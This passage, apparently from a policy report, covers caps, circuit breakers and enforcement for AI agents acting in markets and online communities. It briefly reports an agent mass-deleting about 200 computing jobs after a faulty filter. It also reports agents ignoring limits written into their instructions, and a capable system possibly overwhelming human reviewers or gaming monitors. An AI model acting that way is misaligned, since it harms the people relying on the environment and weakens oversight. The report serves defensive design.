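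These results are compatible with the simulated crashes. Hansen and Lee tested whether agents copy other traders, but Wang and Saxena's agents did not need to copy anyone because nearly all of them received the same headline. An agent's trust in its own information offers little protection if many other agents have the same information.

How similarly agents act also depends on the model and the prompt. *Machine Spirits* (2026) found a wide range of behaviour across models in a laboratory market with six agents. Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, ran simulated markets on 14 models and found that agents expected recent price movements to continue and traded closely on those forecasts. Prompts written to suppress these habits made price bubbles smaller, and prompts that strengthened them made bubbles bigger. A deployer who gives thousands of agents the same prompt may therefore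 unintentionally synchronise them.

All of this evidence comes from laboratories and simulations. In their survey *Agentic Trading*, Xia, You and colleagues (2026) note a lack of studies on the combined effect of many agents on markets at scale. Nagaraj and Lee add that no experiment has tested whether agents move together more when markets are under stress, which is when it would matter most.

### Kohli's simulated market

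The most detailed test of a shared cap is also a simulation. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) models AI agents that manage money for thousands of clients. Each agent predicts which shares will do well, adjusts the client's portfolio, runs an automatic risk check and trades. Half the agents sell when volatility rises above a target, and 30% halve their holdings after a loss of 15%. Clients also consult their agents more often after large price movements.

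Kohli simulated the price movements that agents do not cause by drawing random blocks, averaging 20 days, from the returns of 20 large American companies between 1990 and 2022. The agents' orders then moved prices according to a version of the square-root law in which the effect fades over time.

Kohli calculated the average correlation between two agents' views as:

ρ = (1 − h) × [ρₓ + (1 − ρₓ) × H]

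H measures how concentrated the model providers are, as the sum of their squared market shares. It is 0.66 because one provider had 80.5% of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026. ρₓ is the correlation between different providers' models, which Kohli set at 0.48 based on Ross and colleagues' results. h is the part of a view specific to the client, set at 0.4. These values give a correlation of 0.49 between agents' views, so the views vary like those of about two independent investors, however many clients there are.

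Splitting the market equally among very many providers would raise that number only to 3.5, because different models' outputs still partly agree. But the value of h is assumed, and if it were 0.8, today's concentrated models would behave like about six investors.

Kohli's main measure, called the tail loss here, is the five-day fall in the share index that the agents' own trading causes in the worst 1% of cases. It was 0.62% when agents held 1% of the market, 1.41% at 5% and 2.16% at 15%. The tail loss therefore grew roughly with the square root of the agents' market share, as expected, since the model assumes the square-root law. At the same market share, agents that checked risk daily and traded at once caused 1.5 to 1.9 times the tail loss of a conventional automated adviser that reviewed each client monthly.

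Kohli also replayed past crises with agents holding 10% of the market. The agents deepened the 2020 crash by 8.6 percentage points. In the 2008 replay, they slightly raised the market's lowest point because they sold early and bought back before the end.

### What reduced the losses

The table shows how several measures changed the tail loss when agents held 5% of the market. The caps limit the agents' combined trading for the day once it passes a trigger. Caps and triggers are both given as shares of daily volume.

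| Measure | Change in tail loss | Days on which the cap applied |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal model providers | about 0% | no cap |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% | no cap |
| Varied risk rules | −52% | no cap |
| Cap of 15%, triggered at 30% | −27% | 10.2% |
| Cap of 10%, triggered at 20% | −35% | 14.6% |
| Cap of 5%, triggered at 10% | −59% | 54.4% |
| Five-day trading, varied rules and the 10% cap | −63% | 0.7% |

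Diversifying the providers did not help the index because the agents' views mostly move money from one share to another. An agent that favors one company sells shares in another to buy it, and the index hardly changes. The damage comes from the risk rules, which make many agents sell everything at the same time. Varying the rules, for example by giving clients different volatility targets, keeps the agents from all selling at once. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) similarly argues that the effect on markets depends less on the models' intelligence than on how institutions connect and govern their agents.

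Diversity still protects against the failure of one provider. When Kohli fed a false, pessimistic view to the agents on one provider's model, the index fell by 1.05% if that provider had 80% of the agents and by 0.19% if it was one of ten providers with equal shares. Wang and Saxena's results are also mixed. Combining three models barely changed how often the fake headline caused a crash, because all three sold in response to it. But when a crash began elsewhere, the mixture deepened it less than the worst model did alone, because one of the three didn't react to falling prices.

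A 10% cap alone would interfere with trading on about one day in seven. In the combination it rarely applied, because slower trading and varied rules had already removed most of the surges. Kohli did not test those two measures together without the cap, so the cap's contribution to the 63% is unknown. The combination left clients no measurably worse off, and it cut the tail loss by 59% to 70% under 14 alternative sets of assumptions.

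The index is the wrong measure for a limit meant to protect one small company's shares. The combination reduced large movements in single shares by only 33%. Kohli recommends using diverse models to counter crowding in single shares, but switching to ten equal providers reduced those movements by 3% at most, well within the margin of error.

### The fragility index

A regulator can't see every client's portfolio or risk rules. Kohli therefore proposes an index that needs only the agents' combined trading, public prices and an estimate of price impact:

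index = c × σ × √s / (1 − κ)

Here c is the constant from the square-root law, σ is daily volatility, and s is the standard deviation of the agents' combined daily net trading as a share of volume. κ measures feedback. If a 1% fall makes agents sell enough to push the price down another 0.2%, κ is 0.2, and repeated rounds of selling turn the original fall into one of 1% / (1 − 0.2) = 1.25%.

Kohli tested the index on 240 simulated markets with randomly chosen settings, using the first half of each five-year run to forecast the tail loss in the second half. In the 80 held-out markets, the index explained 56% of the variation in tail loss, compared with 23% for the agents' market share and none for the concentration of providers. Leaving out κ made no difference, which suggests that a regulator could start with the simpler top line of the formula.

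The average error was 0.39 percentage points, against a median tail loss of 0.87%. The index is therefore accurate enough to tell a fragile market from a sturdy one, but too rough to set a cap. The test also favours the index, because the same simulator, with the same impact law, produced all 240 markets.

The whole study has further limits. Kohli's agents follow fixed rules and are not language models. The 20 shares are among the most heavily traded in the world, and no trader in the model anticipates the agents' orders and profits from them. The simulation contains no thin markets, where the caps matter most, so a cap of 10% of volume should not be copied to a share that trades a few times a day. At a volatility of 8%, the square-root law predicts that an order for 10% of volume would move the price by about 2%.

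### Sharing out the cap

Kohli leaves open which agents may trade when the cap applies. Suppose an exchange limits agents to a combined 10,000 dollars of orders a day in a small company's stock. A hobbyist wants to trade 1,000 dollars, a small fund 4,000 and a large firm 15,000. The large firm has the fastest software, and the small fund bids the most per dollar of allowance. Last year the large firm did 80% of the agents' trading and the fund 20%. The table shows what each would get.

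| Rule | Hobbyist | Small fund | Large firm | Whom the rule favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares, with unused parts passed on | 1,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 | Small users, and anyone with extra accounts |
| First come, first served | 0 | 0 | 10,000 | Whoever has the fastest software |
| Auction | 0 | 4,000 | 6,000 | Whoever expects to gain most and can pay |
| Past use | 0 | 2,000 | 8,000 | Established users |

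First come, first served is the easiest rule to run, but it can defeat the purpose of the cap. If the allowance renews at midnight, every agent has a reason to send its order one second after midnight, and the crashes Wang and Saxena describe came from orders that arrived together. An exchange that uses this rule should release the allowance in small portions through the day.

An auction brings in money, which a website could spend on servers or an open-source project could spend on reviewers. But the highest bidder may plan to profit from moving the price, as in the attack that Aave's advisers guarded against. An auction would also let companies buy the attention of community volunteers who never offered to sell it.

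Dividing the limit according to past use avoids sudden losses for people who rely on their existing access, but it shuts out newcomers and rewards activity whether or not it is useful. Airlines have flown nearly empty planes to keep airport slots they would otherwise lose, and an agent could similarly place pointless orders to protect its share.

Equal shares seem the best default for a fragile environment, if someone can check who is behind each account. But the shares can be too small to use. The small market in the previous section had a cap of 44 dollars, which leaves 44 cents for each of 100 deployers. A daily lottery that gives one deployer the full amount would be just as fair over time and would make a trade possible.

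### Assigning shares instead of announcing what is left

An environment operator might hope to avoid this by publishing the remaining capacity and letting agents adjust. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) tested a similar approach in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*. Sixteen agents each had one job to complete on either of two simulated servers. In the decisive round, nine agents still had jobs to complete, and server A could process six jobs and server B two. All nine saw a record showing that server A, which had been down, was working again.

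With four of the five models tested, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, nearly every agent chose server A, which completed six jobs while server B stood idle. The fifth model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, sent too many jobs to server B and completed 4.9 jobs on average. Agents with identical information and no contact could have averaged 7.4 jobs if each had chosen server A with a probability of 74%. Telling two of the models that nine agents were competing did not solve the problem.

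Giving each agent a different random number, without explaining its purpose, raised the average number of completed jobs to 7.25 for both Sol and Gemini. Sol's agents did worse when they all received the same number than when they received none. Claude Haiku 5.5's agents ignored the unexplained numbers. When the instructions matched every number to a server, Haiku's and Sol's agents followed them exactly and completed an average of 7.46 jobs. Only assigning the agents directly, seven to one server and two to the other, guarantees that all eight jobs are completed.

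Johnson's experiments with small models also support assignment. When places were scarce, agents that decided by a coin flip, weighted so that the expected number of users matched the capacity, caused less overload than agents that learned from experience. With one place for seven agents, the group of learning agents that suited the conditions won 84% of the time even though the system was overloaded in 91.5% of rounds, so those agents had no incentive to change. Coin flips can still cause overload. If seven agents each try for two places with a probability of 2/7, more than two turn up in about 32% of rounds. An operator can prevent this by drawing two names, but only if it has a list of the agents.

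### Counting agents and checking identities

An operator can cap the total without identifying agents if the cap covers people and agents alike, as Aave's caps did. To cap only agents, the operator must know which accounts belong to them. A broker that gives agents separate accounts knows this, but a website that receives disguised bots doesn't. To divide the cap fairly, the operator must also know which agents have the same deployer.

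Accounts alone don't show how many separate participants share a limit. People whom the curl project banned could open new accounts the next day, and anyone can create a thousand cryptocurrency wallets in minutes. Computer scientists call the use of many false identities a Sybil attack. John Douceur showed in 2002 that without a trusted authority to vouch for identities, one participant can almost always pose as many.

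American brokers already verify their customers' identities, so a broker could enforce a cap per person at little extra cost. Enforcing the cap across brokers requires linking each person's trades at all of them. The United States built a database, the Consolidated Audit Trail, that lets regulators follow a customer's orders from one broker to another. Critics objected to the government holding so much personal information, and in 2025 the SEC stopped requiring brokers to report individual customers' names, addresses and birth years to the database.

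Identity checks do more harm in communities that depend on pseudonyms. A wiki editor who writes about a repressive government may be in danger if the wiki keeps a copy of their passport. Instead, an outside body could check each person once and issue a credential. The person could then use cryptography to prove to a wiki that they have not already registered there, without giving a name. If the credential produces a different pseudonym on every site, nobody can link a person's activity across sites, which protects their privacy but also prevents anyone from adding that activity up. A refundable deposit for each agent is simpler and requires no proof of identity, but it favours deployers with money.

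### Adding up trades without revealing clients

Somebody enforcing a cap across several brokers needs to know the agents' total but not who traded what. Kohli proposes secure aggregation, in which each broker hides its figure by adding random numbers that cancel out when the brokers' figures are summed.

Suppose the agents at brokers A, B and C have net sales of 40, −10 and 25 thousand dollars. Each pair of brokers secretly agrees on a random number, which one adds to its figure and the other subtracts from its own. A and B choose 70, A and C choose 15, and B and C choose 30. Broker A reports 40 + 70 + 15 = 125, broker B reports −10 − 70 + 30 = −50, and broker C reports 25 − 15 − 30 = −20. The regulator adds the reports and gets 55, the true total, but can't work out any broker's own figure.

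The sum of agents' actions can also be used to measure how similarly they act. Kohli rescales each client's trading to have a variance of 1, then adds up the results each day. With 1,000 independent clients, the square of the daily sum averages 1,000. If all the clients trade identically, it averages 1,000,000. Dividing the square of the number of clients by this average gives the effective number of independent agents, which is 1,000 when the clients are independent and 1 when they trade identically.

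A published total can still reveal one client's order, because if everyone else trades the same amount as yesterday, any change in the total comes from that client. Kohli therefore uses differential privacy, which adds random noise so that the published figures look almost the same whether or not any one client took part. With 10 million clients, a cap based on the noisy total and one based on the exact total each cut the tail loss by 41% in this set of runs. With 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting, noise triggered the cap on an extra 23 days in every 100, and the tail loss fell by only 24%.

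Noise therefore protects privacy with the least loss of accuracy in large markets. In a share with 20 active clients, noise strong enough to hide one of them would obscure the total. But a share that small often trades on a single exchange, which can add up the orders on its own book. Brokers would only need to label the orders that come from agents.

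## Adding automatic halts

A cap depends on a forecast of how far an action will disturb the environment. The forecast can be wrong, and other people can disturb the environment at the same time. A circuit breaker reacts to what has happened, whoever caused it. If a thousand other people are selling a share and its price has dropped by 10%, an agent with most of its cap unused could still add to the fall, but a breaker would stop the agent.

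A deployer can set a much tighter threshold for its circuit breaker than an environment operator can, because the deployer's breaker stops only its own agent, while the operator's stops everyone. An exchange that halts trading by mistake locks out every buyer and seller, but an agent that its deployer halts by mistake just misses a few trades.

Stopping every kind of action can make things worse. The crash of May 2010 deepened as buyers disappeared, so in a falling market an agent should stop selling but may go on buying. An American rule similarly restricts short selling (selling borrowed shares) but not buying. Once a share has fallen by 10% from the previous day's close, short sellers may not sell at or below the best bid for the rest of that day and the next.

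### American halts and price bands

The United States introduced market-wide halts after the crash of October 1987. The present thresholds, which date from 2013, are based on falls in the S&P 500 index from the previous day's close. A fall of 7% or 13% stops all share trading for 15 minutes, unless it happens at or after 3:25 p.m., shortly before the market closes. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day.

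The S&P 500 covers large companies, so a small company's shares could become worthless without triggering any of these halts. After the 2010 crash, regulators and exchanges added price bands for individual shares. An exchange may not execute a trade outside a band around the reference price, roughly the average price over the previous five minutes. If the lowest asking price stays at the bottom of the band for 15 seconds, or the highest bid stays at the top, trading pauses for at least five minutes.

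| Share | Reference price | Width of the band | Permitted prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavily traded | $100 | 5% | $95 to $105 |
| Thinly traded | $10 | 10% | $9 to $11 |
| Either kind, priced from $0.75 to $3 | $2 | 20% | $1.60 to $2.40 |
| Either kind, priced below $0.75 | $0.40 | 15 cents or 75%, whichever is less | $0.25 to $0.55 |

The heavily traded group consists of companies in the S&P 500 and Russell 1000 indexes, plus some exchange-traded funds. Near the end of the day, the bands double in width for this group and for shares priced at $3 or less.

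Thinly traded shares get wider bands because their prices jump even on a normal day. Suppose a share last traded at its best bid of $9.60, and the best ask is $10.40. A 5% band would end at $10.08, so nobody could buy at $10.40. A 10% band would end at $10.56 and allow the trade.

Volatility matters in the same way. The next table assumes that a price follows a random walk and that a breaker continuously compares it with the price at the start of the day. The last column shows how often the breaker would stop trading when nothing had gone wrong.

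| Threshold, as a multiple of daily volatility | Share with 2% volatility | Share with 8% volatility | Days with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 8% | 63% |
| 2 | 4% | 16% | 9% |
| 3 | 6% | 24% | 0.5% |

Real prices make extreme moves much more often than a random walk does. The S&P 500 typically moves by about 1% in a day, yet it fell by 7% on four days in March 2020.

A wide band avoids false alarms but gives thin shares less protection, even though a given order moves their prices further. An agent could push the $10 share down by 9%, eighteen times a tolerance of 0.5%, without causing a pause. The reference price is a recent average, so it falls as the share price falls. If the thin share fell steadily by 3% a minute, it would stay within 10% of that average and could lose 46% of its value in 20 minutes. Protection in thin markets therefore has to come mainly from the cap.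 The deployer can add a tighter breaker for its own agent, based on the mid-price so that trades alternating between the bid and the ask don't set it off.

### The European approach

European exchanges choose their own thresholds. In April 2025 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), an EU regulator, sent the European Commission a draft standard on how to choose them. The draft appears in ESMA's *Final Report On Systematic Internaliser notification (new ITS), on the volume cap* (2025) and contains no percentages. An exchange would have to write down its method, review it at least once a year and be able to justify its thresholds. The method should consider:

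- the instrument's liquidity and price level
- its volatility
- the exchange's trading system and rules
- prices on the exchange itself that could serve as a reference
- prices in related markets, where needed
- how often the breaker was triggered in previous years

Price level matters partly because prices move in fixed steps. If a share costs 10 cents and the smallest step is one cent, the price can't change by less than 10%.

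The draft also calls for two reference prices, one static and one dynamic, unless the exchange shows its national regulator that one is enough. A dynamic reference, such as the last trade, helps detect a sudden jump, while a static one, such as the day's opening price, helps detect a slow slide like the 3%-a-minute fall that the American bands miss.

Some respondents to ESMA's consultation objected that neither suits bonds. Dealers set most bond prices away from the exchange, so the price of a rarely traded bond can change a lot between trades without any disorder. ESMA responded by letting venues without a central order book or periodic auctions use other mechanisms if they can show these work better. A wiki or a mailing list has the same problem, because a large change after a quiet month may be healthy.

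The Commission does not appear to have adopted the standard by September 2026. The EU's law database then still listed the regulation that the standard would repeal, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), as in force. The law firm Dillon Eustace's *MiFID Monitor Q2 2026* (2026) reports that another part of ESMA's package, on volume caps, became law in June 2026. The Commission has postponed 115 other financial measures until at least October 2027, but CMS's *Commission letter on de-prioritisation of financial services level 2* does not list the circuit-breaker standard among them. For now, ESMA's older guidelines on calibration still apply.

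### Do halts calm a market?

A halt gives buyers time to notice a low price and gives traders time to check whether an order was a mistake. But the prospect of a halt could also frighten people into selling early. Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing modeled this in a 2024 paper. Investors in their model trade to share risk, and the more optimistic ones borrow to buy more shares. A halt would prevent these borrowers from reducing their positions, so they sell as the price nears the threshold that triggers it. Their selling lowers the price and increases volatility, which makes the halt more likely. Economists call this the magnet effect. Because the market in the model works well without halts, the model can show the harm they do but not the benefit of stopping a faulty program.

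China's experience seems to fit the theory. On January 4, 2016, the country began halting stock trading for 15 minutes when the CSI 300, an index of large companies, moved 5%, and for the rest of the day when it moved 7%. The index fell 7% that same day, about six minutes after trading resumed from the first halt. On January 7 it did so again, about two minutes after trading resumed and within half an hour of the market's opening. The regulator suspended the rule that night.

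China's thresholds were only 2 percentage points apart, compared with 6 in the United States, so traders had good reason to sell quickly once the market reopened. But China also had weak manufacturing figures and a falling currency that week, and investors expected a ban on sales by large shareholders to end. Two days of trading are too few to separate these causes. Later that month, with no breaker in place, the main indexes fell by about 6% in a day.

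Halting many individual securities at once causes a different problem. On August 24, 2015, American exchanges paused trading 1,278 times in 471 securities. Most of these securities were exchange-traded funds, whose shares represent a basket of other securities. Dealers value such a fund using the prices of the shares it holds. That morning many of those shares had not opened or had paused, so dealers quoted cautiously or withdrew. One large fund that tracks the S&P 500 briefly traded about a quarter below its previous close, while the index was down by about 5%.

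The count shows that halts can spread trouble between connected environments. If a breaker stops the agents that maintain a shared software library, for example, agents in every project that depends on it may also have to wait. The count doesn't measure how much harm the pauses did, because the securities that paused were the ones whose prices were already moving most.

To address this selection problem, Nikolaus Hautsch and Akos Horvath compared trading pauses on Nasdaq with similar price movements that did not lead to a pause in a 2019 study. They found that pauses interrupted price trends and helped traders find a new price, but volatility and spreads increased afterwards. These results suggest that a pause helps correct a wrong price but doesn't calm the market.

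The market-wide thresholds had their main test in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread.

| Date | When the 7% halt began | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|
| March 9 | 9:34 a.m. | −7.6% |
| March 12 | 9:35 a.m. | −9.5% |
| March 16 | 9:30 a.m. | −12.0% |
| March 18 | 12:56 p.m. | −5.2% |

The market did not reach the 13% threshold on any of the four days. In 2021, a working group of exchanges and financial firms concluded that the halts had worked as intended and appeared to have calmed the market. It found no significant magnet effect. However, the exchanges were assessing their own rule, and on three of the four days the halt came within six minutes of the 9:30 opening, which left little time for a rush to develop. The Federal Reserve was also taking emergency measures that month, and nobody knows how prices would have moved without the halts.

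The market-wide evidence therefore favours thresholds that are far apart and well outside normal movement, but all of it concerns people and conventional trading programs. Language-model agents might be less likely to rush to trade before a halt if they don't anticipate being trapped, or more likely if thousands of them read the same rule and draw the same conclusion.

### A proposal for networks of agents

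*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes circuit breakers for AI agents. The Google DeepMind researchers imagine large numbers of agents trading services inside a controlled market, separated from the open internet and from real financial systems. They worry that such a network could develop abilities that no single agent has, so their breakers are meant to prevent more than price crashes.

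An automatic system would watch for volatility, a rapid rise in transactions between agents, one group of agents monopolising a resource, or a surge in the number of new tools that agents create. Its response would depend on how serious the problem was. At first, the system might raise the cost of each transaction or limit the request rate of the fastest agents, or of one part of the market. In the most serious cases, it would pause all non-essential agent activity.

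Charging agents more to act, instead of halting them, lets those with urgent work pay to continue. It also avoids the fear of being trapped that causes the magnet effect. But a higher price deters only agents that respond to prices. A faulty agent with a large budget might keep paying, so the system also needs a rate limit.

A halt has to stop both the agent and the work it has handed to others. If an agent asks ten other agents to collect data and each of them asks ten more, pausing only the first agent leaves 110 running. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want the system to keep track of every delegated process.

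The proposal is an untested design that gives no threshold for any trigger, doesn't define "non-essential", and concerns future networks rather than today's agents. The closest test among the studies of AI trading is Wang and Saxena's simulation, in which loss limits and order caps did not prevent every crash.

### Halts in communities

Communities already halt activity, mostly by hand. GitHub lets maintainers temporarily restrict comments, issues and pull requests to people with some history on the site or in the project, for between a day and six months. curl's month-long pause on vulnerability reports was also a halt. On Wikipedia, many bots run on the program AutoWikiBrowser, which stops when somebody leaves a message on the bot's talk page. Any editor who sees a bot making mistakes can therefore stop it without finding its operator.

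An automatic version needs something to measure, and the number of submissions waiting or under review is an obvious choice. The queue formula used earlier for reviewers also gives the chance that this backlog contains at least n submissions:

chance = (arrivals / capacity)ⁿ

Suppose a project can review 10 submissions a week and people send 8. Without any agents, the backlog reaches 10 about 11% of the time and 20 about 1% of the time. The project could set up tiers like these, which are invented:

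| Backlog | Response | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Each agent may have only one submission open. | The backlog falls below 6. |
| 20 | Agents may not submit anything new. | The backlog falls below 10. |
| 30 | Newcomers may not submit anything new. | The maintainers decide. |

Each restriction lifts at a lower backlog than the one that triggered it. If agents had to stop at a backlog of 20 and could resume at 19, they would stop and start with almost every review, and the backlog would never shrink much.

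These halts last far longer than those in a stock market. With the agents stopped, the backlog shrinks by two submissions a week, so getting from 20 to 10 takes about five weeks. If people send 9.5 submissions a week, the same drop takes about 20 weeks. Even without agents, the backlog would then be at least 20 for more than a third of the time, so the project has no room for them.

A backlog trigger misses harm that creates no backlog, such as that from the undisclosed persuasion experiment on Reddit. To catch such harm, a community could halt an agent after enough complaints, or let any trusted member stop it. The second option works better in small communities, which may have only two active members to complain.

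### Deciding when to restart

The simplest restart rule is a timer, like the 15-minute halt in American markets. A timer is predictable and nobody has to be available to end the halt, but it restarts a faulty agent even if nobody has fixed it.

When trading in a single share is paused, it restarts through an auction. The exchange collects orders without executing them, then chooses a single price at which the most shares can change hands. After August 2015 the American exchanges changed their rules so that a share resumes trading everywhere only after its main exchange has reopened it. If too many orders remain unmatched within the permitted price range, that exchange extends the pause by five minutes and widens the range. Trading in the share therefore stays paused until there are enough buyers and sellers.

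Software engineers use a different method, also called a circuit breaker, when one program depends on another. If its requests fail repeatedly, the dependent program stops sending them. After a set time, it sends a few as a test and resumes normal traffic only if they succeed. This method suits AI agents well. After a halt, an agent could place one small order or submit one change, wait to see the effect, then raise its limit gradually.

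Tomašev and colleagues propose that the system refer each halt for analysis and resume full operation only after the problem has been classified and, if necessary, contained. That is the right rule when an agent may be at fault, but many small environments have nobody to do the analysis. If a disturbance began elsewhere, a deployer could let its agent restart once measurements show that the disturbance has passed, but require a person's approval if the agent's own actions may have contributed.

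Restarting after a halt can cause a surge. If 100 agents may each post one message an hour and unused allowance carries over, they could post 600 messages as soon as a six-hour halt ends. The deployer should cancel the allowance that agents didn't use during the halt, and have each agent wait a random time before resuming. Agents should also discard orders they prepared before the halt, since those orders rely on old prices.

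### Triggering a halt on purpose

Setting off a breaker in a thin market can be cheap, whereas moving the S&P 500 by 7% would take an enormous amount of money. Suppose a cryptocurrency pool holds 200,000 dollars and 200,000 tokens, and agents stop whenever the price moves by 10%. An attacker can raise the price by 10% with about 9,760 dollars and sell the tokens back at once. If nobody else trades in between and the pool charges a 0.3% fee on each trade, the attack costs about 60 dollars.

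An attacker might trigger a halt to shut out competing agents before making a purchase, or to keep agents from correcting a false price. In a community, an attacker might want to silence somebody. If ten complaints are enough to stop an agent, one person with ten accounts can stop it. A vandal can stop a useful Wikipedia bot with the same message that stops a faulty one, at least until the bot's operator notices.

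An attack costs more if a disturbance has to last before it triggers a halt. The American bands do this by waiting 15 seconds before a pause. In the pool, a breaker could use the average price over half an hour. That would give other traders time to sell at the inflated price and push it back down. Once the price was back at its old level, the attacker's tokens would be worth about 450 dollars less than they cost. To keep the price up, the attacker would have to pay again each time this happened. But the delay also lets a real crash run longer, so the agent still needs its cap.

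Tiered responses also help if the first restrictions apply to the accounts causing the disturbance. An attacker who floods a market with transactions to force a halt gains little if the operator slows only the attacker's accounts, but succeeds if the operator pauses everyone. This defence depends on the operator knowing which accounts belong together.

Secrecy is harder to judge. Tomašev and colleagues would withhold details of the monitoring systems so that agents can't game them. ESMA's draft would instead require exchanges to publish how their breakers work, including the permitted price range if they use price collars (limits outside which the exchange rejects trades). Publication lets honest traders plan and outsiders criticise a bad rule, but it also gives attackers a target and may encourage a rush to trade before a halt. An operator could publish the type of trigger, the consequences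 and the restart rule, but give only a range for the threshold, such as 8% to 12%. An attacker who can set off the breaker for 60 dollars will still find the threshold by trial and error, so secrecy can't replace a trigger that is expensive to reach.

Repeated false alarms can also make the people who approve restarts less careful. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a highly capable system might send human reviewers more requests than they can check. An attacker could do the same by repeatedly triggering halts. A maintainer who has approved 30 restarts in a week after finding nothing wrong may approve the next one without checking. Several halts in a short period should therefore lead to a longer pause and a different reviewer.

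## Enforcing the limit and deciding what happens when it is reached

*Give the Agent a Budget, Not a Token* (Malhotra, 2026) describes an agent at the AI company Anthropic that set out to delete computing jobs it considered no longer useful. Part of its command returned nothing, which removed the filter meant to select those jobs, so the command matched every job. The agent deleted about 200 in 90 seconds and disrupted the work of roughly 20 engineers. It had Malhotra's access rights, which allowed any number of deletions. Afterwards, a neighbouring team added a check that rejects deletions above a fixed number per hour. Malhotra estimates that such a limit would have stopped the agent after a few tens of jobs.

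### Why the check sits outside the model

An agent may not follow a limit written into its instructions. Malhotra reports that one such instruction worked only about 80% of the time. At that rate, an agent has an 89% chance of breaking the rule at least once in ten independent attempts. A language model can also mistake a reply for permission to spend, or pay twice after an unexpected retry, according to the Amazon text that HKU SPACE reposted. A separate program that compares each request with the remaining allowance avoids these problems. It doesn't consider the agent's reasons, so neither the agent nor an outsider who has misled the agent can get an exception by arguing for one. Stating the limit in the instructions is still useful, because the agent can then plan its work to fit.

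The check can sit at several points between the agent and the environment, and each has a gap.

| Where the check sits | What it covers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The deployer's tool or proxy (a program that relays the agent's requests) | Every request the agent sends through it | Requests through other tools |
| Wallet | Payments and transfers | Actions that cost nothing, such as posting a message |
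| Broker | All orders from its own customers | Orders through other brokers |
| Receiving service, such as an exchange or a wiki | Everything that happens there | The agent's actions elsewhere, and agents disguised as people |

On many blockchains, a wallet's owner can permit someone else to take tokens up to a stated amount. When an agent grants this permission, Circle counts the full amount against the agent's limit, even if the recipient takes less. But Circle's rules don't cancel permissions granted earlier, and the recipient can use those without going through Circle. A deployer who adds a cap to an existing wallet should therefore cancel old permissions first.

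### One action, step by step

Suppose an agent may buy up to $104 worth of a thinly traded share before the price has had time to recover. It has already bought $40 worth and now wants $80 more.

1. **Request.** The agent asks its trading tool to buy 80 dollars' worth. The deployer's proxy adds the agent's identity, so the agent can't get a new allowance by changing its name.
2. **Measurement.** The proxy reads the order book and the latest volume figures. Sellers have withdrawn since the morning, and the new calculation gives a cap of 90 dollars.
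3. **Comparison.** The proxy subtracts the 40 dollars already used, which leaves 50.
4. **Decision.** The proxy can refuse the order or reduce it to 50 dollars. If it reduces the order, it deducts the 50 dollars before sending it.
5. **Log.** The proxy records the request, the measurements, the decision and the result.

The early deduction matters when an agent sends several requests at once. If the proxy waited for the exchange to confirm each purchase, two 50-dollar orders could both pass the check before either counted against the limit. The Amazon Web Services (AWS) payment service for agents also checks a payment against the budget before signing it, and restores the deduction if signing fails.

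If a measurement is missing or too old, the proxy should refuse the order or apply the cap for the smallest size class. The log should include the measurement and when it was taken, so that people can tell later whether a harmful order passed because the cap was too loose or because the data were wrong.

### Who has the data

The deployer can add up everything its agent does but often can't see the state of the environment, such as how many hours a project's reviewers have left this week. The environment operator may know the state but can't see what the agent does elsewhere. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, describes the same problem in shopping. A customer tells an agent to find a shirt but not buy it, and the agent orders it anyway. The agent's provider has the instruction, the shop has the order and the payment service has the charge, but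 no record connects all three.

Luitel proposes that each task carry a signed statement of what the user allowed and a reference number that appears in every company's records. A shop would check the purchase against the statement before accepting it. Google's Agent Payments Protocol provides some of this, but it doesn't settle who bears a loss or how long companies must keep their records.

A scaled limit also needs the environment operator to send information back to the deployer. With MediaWiki's maxlag setting, the wiki already does this by refusing requests when its database falls behind. An exchange could similarly publish how much agents may still trade in a share that day.

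### Limits in current products

GitHub's agentic workflows let a project run an agent automatically, for example when someone reports a bug. The agent can read the project but can't change it. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* explains that the agent submits requests and a separate job with write permission carries them out, up to a maximum for each type of action. GitHub's *Example* adds that the system blocks any type of action the project has not listed in advance.

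| Product | What it limits | Default or setting | Does the limit vary with the environment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub agentic workflows | New issues, comments and pull requests | 1 of each per run | No |
| GitHub agentic workflows | Review comments on code | 10 per run | No |
| Circle wallet | Transfers of USDC and EURC | 100 USDC a month | Only if the deployer sets separate limits for different blockchains |
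| AWS agent payments | Spending in one session | An optional budget and an expiry time | No |
| Visa's service for agents | Card purchases | Amounts and types of shop that the customer chooses | Only by type of shop |
| Deletion check at Anthropic | Deletions of computing jobs | A fixed number an hour | Separate allowances for different parts of the system |

None of these products measures the environment and recalculates the limit. The deletion check comes closest to the size classes suggested earlier, because Malhotra recommends a larger allowance in an agent's own area than in one that engineers share. Visa's limits are hard for an agent to bypass because they are built into the card network, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Gives AI Shopping Agents ‘Intelligent Commerce’ Superpowers*. But they protect the cardholder, not the shop or its other customers.

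GitHub's defaults are fixed, but the people who set up a workflow usually run the project it acts on, so they can raise the limit if they have time to review more. The limit applies to each run, however, so a workflow that runs 100 times a day can still post 100 comments. Projects can also limit how often one person starts a workflow, to between 1 and 10 runs per period, but people with permission to change the project are exempt by default.

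Agents that start other agents need particularly low limits. GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls* warns that a workflow could start three agents that each start three more. After five rounds, there would be 363 agents, compared with five if each could start only one. GitHub therefore lets a workflow assign work to only one agent by default. For starting other workflows, *Rate Limiting Controls* gives a default limit of one, while the newer *Safe Outputs* gives three. Deployers should therefore set such limits explicitly.

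### A partly open sandbox

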